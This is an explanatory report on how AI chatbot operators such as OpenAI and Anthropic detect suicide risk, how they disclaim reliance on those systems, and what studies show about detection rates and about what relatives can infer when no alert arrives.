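# User Reliance on Crisis Detection That AI Operators Disclaim

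## What do operators build to detect crises, and what do they disclaim?

Crisis detection in a chatbot means automatically recognizing that a user may be at serious risk, mainly of suicide. Software monitors the conversation, and signs of danger can trigger a panel of helpline numbers, a review by trained staff or, in some products, a message to a relative or friend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run such systems. Both also state in public documents that the product is no substitute for professional care.

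Many people could depend on crisis detection despite the disclaimers. The US public broadcaster NPR, in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), estimated from OpenAI's figures that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If some of them or their families rely on the software to detect danger, each failure does more harm than it would if nobody relied on it. Operators know this, and the disclaimer is part of their response.

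### The basic terms

The operator is the company that runs the user-facing product and writes its terms. A safety behaviour is something a system does to prevent harm, such as showing a helpline or alerting a contact, whether or not anyone promised it. A disclaimer is a statement by the operator that it does not promise a behaviour or accept responsibility if the behaviour fails. Several operators have built a safety behaviour and disclaimed it on the same day.

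Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot most evenings and has named her brother as the person the operator may alert. If she is in danger and tells the chatbot, but her brother gets no alert, that is a miss. If he gets an alert when she is only drafting a short story about a character who wants to die, that is a false alarm. If he calls her because the alert advised him to, that is compliance with alerts. If months pass without an alert and he stops asking how she is because he takes the silence to mean she is fine, that is reliance on silence.

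The brother can have either habit without the other. If he acts on alerts, a false alarm leads him to make a needless and perhaps awkward phone call. Taking silence to mean that all is well does no harm until the system misses a crisis, and then the harm may be great. A warning that alerts are sometimes wrong does little to correct this second habit.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a free, optional feature for adults on 7 May 2026. The user names one other adult in the settings, and OpenAI sends that person an invitation. The feature turns on only if he or she accepts within a week. Automated monitoring then looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When it finds some, OpenAI warns the user in the chat that it may alert the contact, and offers a few ways to start a conversation with that person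 directly. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they judge it serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message by email, text or in the app. The message gives only the general reason and a request to check in, without a transcript or details of the chat.

Human reviewers see only the conversations that the software flags, so they can stop a false alarm before it reaches a trusted contact but can't catch a crisis that the software missed. OpenAI's help article *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that a user who has seen no notice can be sure that no human will review the conversation and no message will go out. Reviewers can also add a few misses of their own by dismissing a real crisis.

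Silence therefore has a definite meaning for the user but not for the contact. A brother who hears nothing cannot tell whether his sister is well, whether the software missed a crisis, or whether a reviewer read her messages and underestimated how serious they were.

OpenAI has given a number only for the speed of the process. It wrote in the announcement that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour", but on the help page it advises people "not to rely on this feature alone for safety". These statements are compatible, since an aim is not a promise and a quick service can still be unreliable, but they leave different impressions because the first gives people a specific time to count on. That hour also covers only the review, after which the contact still has to see the message and reach the person. OpenAI did not state in the announcement how often its reviewers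 meet the target.

OpenAI advises people not to rely on the feature alone because the trusted contact "may not always be available right away". That is true, but it concerns the contact's availability rather than the detector's reliability. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI acknowledges that no system is perfect and that a notification may not match what the person is going through. *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI's guide for contacts, repeats this. OpenAI doesn't state outright in either place that someone may be in danger without the contact receiving a notification, though a careful reader can infer it from the repeated use of "may", as in "may notify your trusted contact". The contact is the person most at risk of taking silence to mean that the user is safe, yet the plainest warning OpenAI gives them is about false alarms.

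The feature also has gaps unrelated to detection accuracy. It covers personal accounts, not the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and universities. When an NPR producer opened a new account in September 2026 to test the feature, she found no mention of Trusted Contact during set-up. She asked about it in voice mode, and the chatbot first replied that she might be thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature does not yet work in voice mode, and that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who seems to be in distress. The company reported "good adoption" but did not disclose how many people have a contact in place.

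The experts whom NPR consulted mostly liked the idea but worried about the timing. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer OpenAI to offer it to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, had held focus groups in which people who live with suicidal thoughts asked for a similar arrangement. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would respond to a chatbot's nudge, because people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. If she is right, the users with the fewest other safeguards are the least likely to enrol.

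### Alerts to parents, and a banner that alerts nobody

Trusted Contact grew out of ChatGPT's parental controls, which OpenAI launched in September 2025. *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (Axios, 2025) reports that a parent can invite a teenager aged 13 to 17 to link accounts. If a conversation seems to pose a serious safety risk, a human reviews it, and if the reviewer agrees, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and app notification. Parents cannot read the chats. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, which ends the alerts.

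Here too, the launch announcement is firmer than the help page. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that if there are signs of acute distress, "we will contact parents". Its help article, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, says OpenAI "may send" a notification, and only "in limited situations". Some difference is natural, since companies write announcements to persuade people to turn a feature on and help pages to describe its limits. But a parent who has read only the announcement will expect more than OpenAI now commits to doing.

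Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking. When it finds them, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline in the user's country, drawn from a directory kept by the company ThroughLine. Under its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic also intends the banner to appear when someone asks how to help another person in distress, and when a user is working on fiction with suicide as a main theme.

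Claude's crisis banner doesn't notify relatives or friends, and the helplines receive nothing from the chat. A false alarm therefore does little harm, since the user can dismiss the banner and carry on. Accordingly, Anthropic writes in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity". OpenAI has to be more cautious with Trusted Contact, where a false alarm gives a friend alarming and very private news. This is probably why OpenAI has people review a flag before a message is sent, though it presents the review simply as a safeguard.

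After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. Users cannot infer anything from its absence during that time. A user whose state gets worse in the second hour will see nothing new from this system, though Claude may still suggest help in its replies. Anthropic publishes the interval on its help page, but it seems unlikely that many people in distress have read it.

In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno searched four developers' websites in December 2025 for any account of how they handle self-harm. They found accounts on the Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek websites, but none on the website of xAI, which makes Grok. None of the four developers named a person or office accountable for responsible conduct.

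### Three kinds of disclaimer

Operators put disclaimers in the contract that users accept when they sign up, in standing notices in the product, and in statements of a particular feature's limits. These disclaimers differ in who sees them and in how much the operator tells the reader to do.

The broadest disclaimers are in the contract terms. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, the company provides its services "as is". Users accept that they use the output at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat it "as a substitute for professional advice". OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain have a separate contract, and elsewhere the limits apply only as far as local law allows. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025)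 follow the same pattern, with a cap of $100 or six months' fees. Users "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy". Anthropic says it prints the main disclaimer in capitals "to make sure that you see it".

Neither contract mentions suicide or crisis detection. The clauses about reliance cover output, meaning what the chatbot writes back. They make sense for a wrong date or bad medical advice, but they fit a missed crisis badly, because an alert that was never sent is not an output and nobody can independently confirm its accuracy. More general language covers the missed crisis, such as OpenAI's refusal to warrant that its services will be "accurate or error free". A user who read all of these terms would not learn whether to expect an alert. It is unclear whether a court would hold the user to them, and the trusted contact, who doesn't need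 a ChatGPT account, may never have accepted them.

Standing notices are also general, but they appear inside the product. The small wellness app menthra, which offers AI companions, asks users to confirm in its *AI Interaction & Crisis Disclaimer Acknowledgement* (2026) that they are talking to artificial intelligence, not a licensed therapist, and that menthra is not an emergency service. Users have to respond to this kind of notice, but they do so only once, perhaps automatically, and probably when they are not in crisis.

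Only a disclaimer about a specific feature can tell people what to do instead. OpenAI's advice on Trusted Contact, for example, tells users to call emergency services or a helpline if safety is in doubt. Replika, a companion app whose users build a continuing relationship with an AI character, is blunter. Its help page tells users in a crisis to "please exit the app and call emergency services right away". Vida Health offers coaching by human coaches through an app. Its *Vida Emergency Contact Policy* says that the company collects an emergency contact for every member, for use if an emergency arises during a live call, but "does not monitor Chat threads". This corrects a false belief that a member who has given Vida a sister's phone number may well hold. Vida is disclaiming a service it doesn't provide, while OpenAI is telling users not to depend on one it does provide. OpenAI's warning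 is harder to convey because each alert that arrives on time gives users a reason to doubt it.

| Operator | Product or feature | What it does | What the operator disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trusted Contact in ChatGPT | Flags a conversation, has staff review it, may message one chosen adult | An emergency service or crisis response system; sole reliance on the feature |
| OpenAI | Parental notifications in ChatGPT | May message a linked parent after review | Alerts outside "limited situations"; any view of the chats |
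| Anthropic | Crisis banner in Claude | Shows helplines and a tool for making a safety plan; alerts nobody | Professional care, diagnosis or treatment, in Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm |
| Replika | Companion chatbot | Listens and chats | Professional help; use of the app in a crisis |
| menthra | AI wellness companions | Chats about wellbeing | Licensed therapy; emergency service |
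| Vida Health | Coaching by people, through an app | May help connect a member to care during a live call | Crisis service; monitoring of chat threads |

Other statements from the operator or the product can also weaken a disclaimer. Replika's founder told MindSite News, in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), that a study had shown the app can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. This claim and the help page could both be right, since an app might help people on most days and be useless in an emergency. But a user who has heard that the app reduces suicidal thoughts has a reason to keep using it when, according to the help page, they should leave.

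The conflict is sharper at Character.AI, a platform where users create and share chatbot characters. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) point out in *No license required* that its rules forbid creators from making characters that give medical advice, yet characters presented as therapists are easy to find. They talked with five of the most popular ones. When asked, all five said the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data. Five characters on one platform are enough to show that a product can contradict its operator's terms, but too few to show how often this happens.

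### The disclaimer inside the answer

Users may also see a disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", in the chatbot's own reply, where they are most likely to notice it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, 100 of them about mental health, to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted a reply as containing a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice; telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

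By that measure, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The drop was steeper on mental health questions. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to them, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only 2025 model to include any.

Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the exact rate of decline is less certain. Sharma and colleagues estimated a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year by fitting a straight line to just four yearly averages, the first of which came from a single model. Individual models also differed widely from the trend. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still included disclaimers in 93.3% of its mental health answers. The researchers accessed the models through the developer interface, so they would not have seen any notices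 that companies display around the chat in their own apps.

In a newer and much larger study, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about treatment for 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case in three voices, as a clinician describing a patient, as a relative, and as the person concerned. A disclaimer that the model was not qualified appeared in 11% of all answers, and in 14% when the question came from a relative or the person concerned. Rates varied widely between models. Twenty-one models disclaimed in fewer than 2% of answers, and one, Qwen 3.5 Plus, in 91%. The three GPT-5.6 models hardly ever did, while Grok 4.6 did in about 40% of its answers to lay people. Among Google's models, the rate fell from around 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% or less with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Disclaimers are rare in most of the best-known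 models, but Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across developers or generations, so it is too simple to say that disclaimers were disappearing as of 2026.

Referrals are still nearly universal. In the same set of answers, 85% advised seeing a professional, rising to 95% among answers to relatives and the people concerned. This measure is the less certain one, because human coders who checked a sample flagged 74% where the automated judge flagged 85%. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put disclaimers and referrals on a single scale and found that 97% of 908 answers pointed the patient to a professional, with more urgent wording for more urgent cases. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers, while Reis and colleagues found an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of the Grok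 3 answers they tested. The questions differed, but the main reason for the gap is surely that the studies defined what they were counting differently.

"See a doctor" is a safety behaviour, and a fairly good one, and should be distinguished here from "I am not a doctor", which is a disclaimer. A typical user of a leading chatbot now sees the advice constantly but almost never sees the disclaimer, so the operator's statement of limits is mostly in places that users have to look for. Sharma and colleagues and Reis and colleagues both included medical emergencies, but only as single messages. None of the three studies tested a longer conversation with a suicidal person or measured what readers did with the advice.

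### Who might rely, and why operators disclaim

Users are the most obvious people to rely on crisis detection, but they may be the least likely to think of it in those terms. Someone in despair isn't usually evaluating a safety system, and their reliance could be just a vague sense that the chatbot would react if things were really bad. Parents and trusted contacts have enrolled, so they know that a system exists, but most of the time they hear nothing from it. Third parties who have agreed to nothing and been shown no disclaimer could also rely on it, such as a flatmate who knows that the app "has something for that", a school counsellor who has read about the parental alerts, or a doctor whose patient talks to a chatbot every night. These possibilities are inferred from how the products work, and only measurement can show who actually relies on detection.

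OpenAI's texts also release nearly everyone from responsibility. The company accepts little of it in the contract, advises users not to depend on the feature alone, and tells the contact in its sample message, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe". That assurance is humane and right, since few people would otherwise accept the role. As a result, emergency services and helplines are the only parties everyone is told to trust, and they learn of the danger only if somebody calls.

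Operators have sound reasons to write this way. No detector is perfect, and at this scale even a small error rate affects many people. If, for illustration, one in ten of the million people a week were in serious danger and a detector missed one in a hundred of those, it would miss a thousand people every week. OpenAI has admitted to similar weaknesses in a related safeguard. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that the company was working to keep its protections reliable in long conversations.

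Emergency services can also send someone to the door, which no chatbot can do. An operator would harm people by letting them think a message to a friend was equivalent. If every voluntary safeguard came with a guarantee, some operators would presumably offer none.

Operators also use disclaimers to protect themselves. Bloomberg Government, in *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), reported that OpenAI changed its usage policies in October 2025 to bar tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. OpenAI said that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said the aim was to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. The wording of a disclaimer is weak evidence of motive, because an operator that cared only about its users might well publish the same warning against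 relying on a feature as one that cared only about its legal exposure. Whether an operator is willing to tell people how often its system misses would be better evidence. OpenAI included no such figure in its announcement of Trusted Contact or in the help pages for users and contacts.

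## How often does the detection work?

Chatbots usually recognize a plain statement of suicidal thoughts and reply with some advice to seek help. It is much less clear how often the separate software behind banners and alerts recognizes one. When outside researchers tested the crisis banner in one OpenAI product, it appeared in fewer than one in five responses to people describing suicidal thoughts. The evidence doesn't support saying that the software behind banners and alerts often detects a crisis.

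A user or a trusted contact needs to know the system's sensitivity, which is the share of real crises that it detects. An operator can't easily work this out from its own records, because a conversation in which the software missed a crisis is recorded like any other. Most published figures therefore come from test conversations, written by people or by other AI models, where the tester knows in advance that the user is at risk.

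### A banner in 41 of 224 responses

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York began testing it. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), mainly measured whether ChatGPT Health told patients to seek care urgently enough. For suicide risk, they wrote seven scenarios in which doctors thought the person should see a doctor within 48 hours.

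Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added clinical data such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had downplayed the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care. This produced 16 variants of each version and 224 responses in all. The researchers recorded whether a "Help is available" banner linking to the US 988 crisis line appeared below each response.

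| Scenario | Severity as the researchers coded it | Banner with clinical data | Banner without clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a method in mind | Active, method | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Active, method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Active, method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| New suicidal thoughts after losing a job | Active, no method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
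| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | Active, no method | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts linked to alcohol | Active, no method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 responses, or 18%. All 41 came from four of the fourteen combinations of scenario and version, and the other ten produced no banner in 160 attempts.

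In the first row, the banner appeared with every response to the original case but with none when normal laboratory results were added. Blood tests don't show whether someone is in danger of suicide, but perhaps the extra data made the message look like a question about test results. In the antidepressant scenario, however, adding clinical data raised the count from 7 to 16, so laboratory values don't consistently switch the banner off.

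The Mount Sinai team drew a stronger conclusion in its publicity. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, said that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably in the less dangerous cases. The counts support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the person had a method in mind, 23 of 96 when the person had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 in the passive scenario, the mildest. All 23 in the middle group came from the antidepressant scenario, whose title calls the thoughts "passive" although the researchers coded them as active. Moving that scenario to the passive group would make the inversion look much stronger, with the banner in 25 of 64 passive responses against 16 of the other 160. Evidence that depends so heavily on how one scenario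 is labelled is weak. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. "Unpredictable" fits the data better than "inverted", though it is hardly more reassuring for someone deciding whether to rely on the banner.

### How far the result carries

The published peer review file explains why there are seven scenarios. The finding about the banner rested on a single scenario in the first draft. One reviewer thought it might be "the biggest failure mode exhibited in the entire study" and asked for more cases, so the researchers added five. They collected the new data on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

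Seven scenarios are still few, and the 16 variants add little, because in twelve of the fourteen combinations the banner appeared either every time or never, whatever the patient's race or insurance. The same reviewer made this objection to the whole study, which reported 960 responses in its main analysis. The 18% is closer to four hits in fourteen tries than to a sensitivity with a margin of error of a few points, and nobody chose the cases to be representative of what people type.

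The messages were also unlike ordinary conversation. Each was a single scripted text with headings such as "Symptoms" and "History", and it required the software to reply with an explanation of at most 150 words, one of four letters for urgency, and a confidence score. Two of the reviewers doubted that real patients write like this. The researchers replied that tidy, complete descriptions were a best case and that real performance was unlikely to be better. That is plausible for asthma, where a patient may leave out the decisive symptom. It is less convincing for suicide, because someone who talks for an hour gives the software many more chances to detect the risk, though they may never state it as plainly as the script did. Elsewhere in their reply, the researchers accepted that only a test on natural messages could show whether their results overstated or understated real performance.

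The written answer can contain appropriate advice even when the banner is missing. In the passive scenario, the banner appeared in 2 of 32 responses. Yet across that scenario and another about a first episode of psychosis, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors did in 1 of 64 responses. In the scenario where laboratory results made the banner disappear, its recommendations on urgency stayed the same. The chatbot evidently identified the need for prompt care in these cases, while the software that controls the banner did not react. But advice to see a doctor tomorrow doesn't give the person a phone number to call tonight, and where an alert to a relative depends on separate software, good advice in the chat doesn't inform the relative.

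The operator may also have withheld some of the missing banners deliberately. Mount Sinai describes the alerts as meant for high-risk situations, and an operator might reasonably set the threshold above passive suicidal thoughts. But a high threshold can't explain why the banner appeared for someone without a method and not for someone with one. The researchers reported banner counts only for the suicide scenarios, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the test. The researchers ran it about four months before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, so it doesn't measure how well that feature's monitoring works. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions.

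### What the chatbot itself notices

VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk in conversation, gives quite different results. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the test's automated scoring against the judgement of clinicians. AI models played users with ten profiles, ranging from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from guarded to open about it. These simulated users held 90 conversations of up to 20 turns or 4,000 words with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians independently rated every conversation on five points, beginning with whether the chatbot detected potential risk and whether it asked a direct question to confirm it.

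The chatbots usually noticed a risk but often didn't find out how serious it was. Clinicians recorded a failure to flag a risk in only 4 of 270 ratings on detection. In 144 of 270 ratings, they recorded that the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. An alert system has to establish this too, since it must distinguish a bad evening from an emergency. In 41 ratings, the clinicians also marked the chatbot down for not giving a specific 24-hour crisis service.

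The miss rate among real users at risk is probably higher than 4 in 270. Some of the test conversations involved no risk, so there was nothing to miss, and the simulated users may have been easier to read than real ones. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 3 out of 5. All ten authors work for Spring Health, a mental health company whose own clinicians did the rating. The code is public, so others can repeat the test.

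Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, reached a similar view of Claude using test accounts that represented teenagers. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 directly, and maintained its response when they pushed back or changed the subject. The review gives a qualitative judgement rather than a rate, but its testers were people using the consumer app, whereas VERA-MH used simulations.

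### The operators' figures

OpenAI has published more numbers than most operators. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the August 2025 version. The company also estimated that replies that fell short had become 65% less common in real use.

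These figures describe replies, and a reply can comply with OpenAI's policy by declining to give dangerous information and suggesting a helpline, whether or not any monitoring software flagged the conversation. The 0.15% is not an independent count of people in danger either, because OpenAI needs some form of detection to produce it. The true share is higher if that detection misses veiled statements and lower if it flags novelists. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

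In a footnote, the company also explained that it can't simply make the detector more sensitive, because catching more unsafe conversations means wrongly flagging more safe ones, which vastly outnumber the unsafe ones when the danger is rare. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are in danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else (both percentages are invented for illustration). It would flag 135 people in danger and about 1,000 who were not, so roughly one flag in eight would be right. Human reviewers can remove the wrong flags, as they do for Trusted Contact. Otherwise, the operator has to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

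Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its three newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk, and that they almost never refused harmless requests on the subject. It tested the models without the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. The classifier that triggers Claude's banner is a separate model, and the post gives no hit rate for it. In its protocol, Anthropic says it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but it gives no rate there either. The protocol describes those systems as part of Anthropic's consumer app, so people using Claude through another company's product can't assume that similar detection is running.

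### Long conversations

The people most likely to rely on a chatbot in a crisis are presumably those who talk to it at length, and models score lower in longer conversations than on single messages. In Anthropic's tests with several turns, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. The older Opus 4.1 scored 56%, compared with 97% on single messages. The gap is due partly to length and partly to the criteria, since the longer tests also required a model to ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing.

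Anthropic also had newer models continue, from partway through, real conversations that users had shared, some of which older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. This test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start that it takes for its own, so it is weak evidence of how often conversations go wrong.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because the models were likely to fail in them. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the two tests must have measured different things. The October post illustrates its result with conversations in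 which the user asks for instructions, whereas the May tests covered danger that emerges gradually, as when an earlier remark changes the meaning of a later request. OpenAI gave no starting rate for the 50% improvement, so the new rate could be, for example, 60% (up from 40%) or 90% (up from 60%).

The May update also let ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one conversation to another, for limited periods and only for serious concerns. This addresses a weakness, since someone can mention despair in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in a new one days later. With the notes, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations improved by 39%, again from an unstated baseline.

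Newer models have improved further, but problems remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on tests in which no single message reveals the user's intention. Anthropic's progress has been less steady. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 recorded some regressions in responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, which the company says it largely fixed by changing the standing instructions in its app. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, its reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Sustaining its judgement over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement", a remark that covers all kinds of harmful requests. The app's instructions helped especially with suicide and self-harm.

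### Why the rates cannot be compared

The 18% for ChatGPT Health and the 99% for Claude can't be compared directly, because Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often a banner appeared, while Anthropic graded replies. They therefore don't show that one company's detection is five times as good as the other's. ChatGPT Health might well have scored high on the same seven scenarios if its replies had been graded in a similar way, and neither study counted Claude's banners on those scenarios.

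The test cases differ just as much. OpenAI fills its tests with conversations that its models have handled badly, so its 91% is probably lower than the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's 99% comes from messages where the risk is clear. Both companies also revise their tests and grading, and both warn readers about comparing scores between editions. OpenAI says that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its newest ones.

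Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as a correct response. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Bentley and colleagues found that their clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons, and most often one called a chatbot's behaviour best practice while another called it potentially very harmful. The automated judges they tested agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But the judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as potentially very harmful, so a test that relies on them will miss some failures.

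Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, says the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what an appropriate response is. Until it does, each operator's rate is mainly useful for comparing that operator's models on the same test.

### What silence is worth

Sensitivity matters so much because it determines what someone can conclude from not receiving an alert. Suppose the brother whose sister named him as her trusted contact would, before considering the app, put the chance that she is in serious danger this month at 2%. Suppose also that the system wrongly raises an alert for 1% of people who are not in danger. These numbers and the sensitivities that follow are illustrative.

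Among 10,000 people like his sister, 200 are in danger and 9,800 are not. The system stays silent about 9,702 of those who are safe. If its sensitivity is 40%, it also stays silent about 120 of the 200 in danger. The chance that a person is in danger despite the silence is then 120 out of 9,822, or about 1.2%. If the sensitivity is 90%, the system misses only 20, and the chance falls to about 0.2%. In general, with p for the risk beforehand, s for sensitivity and f for the rate of false alarms:

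risk after silence = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the system detects 90% of crises, the brother learns a good deal when his phone doesn't ring, since the risk is a tenth of what it was. If it detects 40%, he learns little and should be almost as worried as before. He can't tell from the lack of a call which rate applies.

Silence should also reassure families less when the starting risk is higher, which is when they have most reason to want reassurance. If his sister has recently been in hospital after a suicide attempt, he might put her starting risk at 20%. If the better system then sent no alert, the risk would still be about 2.5%, higher than the 2% starting risk in the first example. With the weaker system, it would be 13%.

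For a relative, the system's effective sensitivity is also lower than any laboratory figure, because the system can detect only what the person tells it. If half of the people in danger never mention it to the chatbot, a detector that catches 90% of the rest catches 45% of the total. The absence of an alert then lowers the brother's risk only from 2% to 1.1%.

A second month without an alert is weaker evidence than the first that a user is not in crisis. The ChatGPT Health results suggest that misses are not random, since ten of the fourteen combinations produced no banner in any of their 16 variants. If misses were random, a system with 40% sensitivity would probably catch a continuing crisis within a few conversations. But a person whose way of describing despair doesn't trigger the software may keep describing it that way, and the software may keep missing it.

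## Do users expect the system to notice a crisis?

Nobody knows how many users expect a chatbot to notice a crisis, because researchers have hardly asked. They have asked why people turn to chatbots in distress, what they would like a chatbot to do, and what they think happens to their data. Many users would like a chatbot to notice, but some seem to choose one because they don't want anyone else to find out. The evidence comes from a few small studies, mostly in the US, which questioned users but not the relatives and friends who might assume a user is safe if they hear nothing.

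### How many people bring distress to a chatbot

Figures for teenagers vary widely with the wording of the question. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 72% of US teenagers have used AI tools as companions. Scripps News reported in October 2025 that nearly one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction or relationships. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots to fill gaps in mental health care.

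The share seems to shrink as the question gets closer to emotional support, but the surveys also sampled different populations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which a little over 60% had used conversational chatbots for any purpose. That is lower than the 72% who had reportedly used AI as a companion, even though companion users should be the narrower group.

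The evidence for adults is weaker. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure that 49% of Americans with mental health concerns have used chatbots for psychological support, but they don't give the sample or the wording. In testimony to a US House committee, Wei (2025) cited company research in which 2.9% of Claude conversations concerned emotional or psychological needs. Because that is a share of conversations, it could reflect a few people who discuss these needs often or many who discussed them once.

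None of this shows that users rely on the system to detect a crisis. People can describe a terrible night to a chatbot without wondering whether it will react, much as they might write in a diary.

### What people wanted it to do

The most detailed survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), covered 202 US adults with mental health problems in the past year who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts during that year, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

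Participants rated how important it was that a chatbot "notices when I am in a crisis", and the average was 4.16 out of 5. All seven qualities on the list scored high, between 3.99 and 4.46, and this one came fifth, behind honesty about limitations and openness about privacy. The ratings measure what participants wanted, which may differ from what they expected. Some may have rated it highly because a chatbot had failed to notice a crisis. The questionnaire had no item on whether they thought their chatbot would notice, or would tell anyone if it did.

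The researchers then asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. They most favoured acknowledging the person and then showing standard crisis resources. They were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

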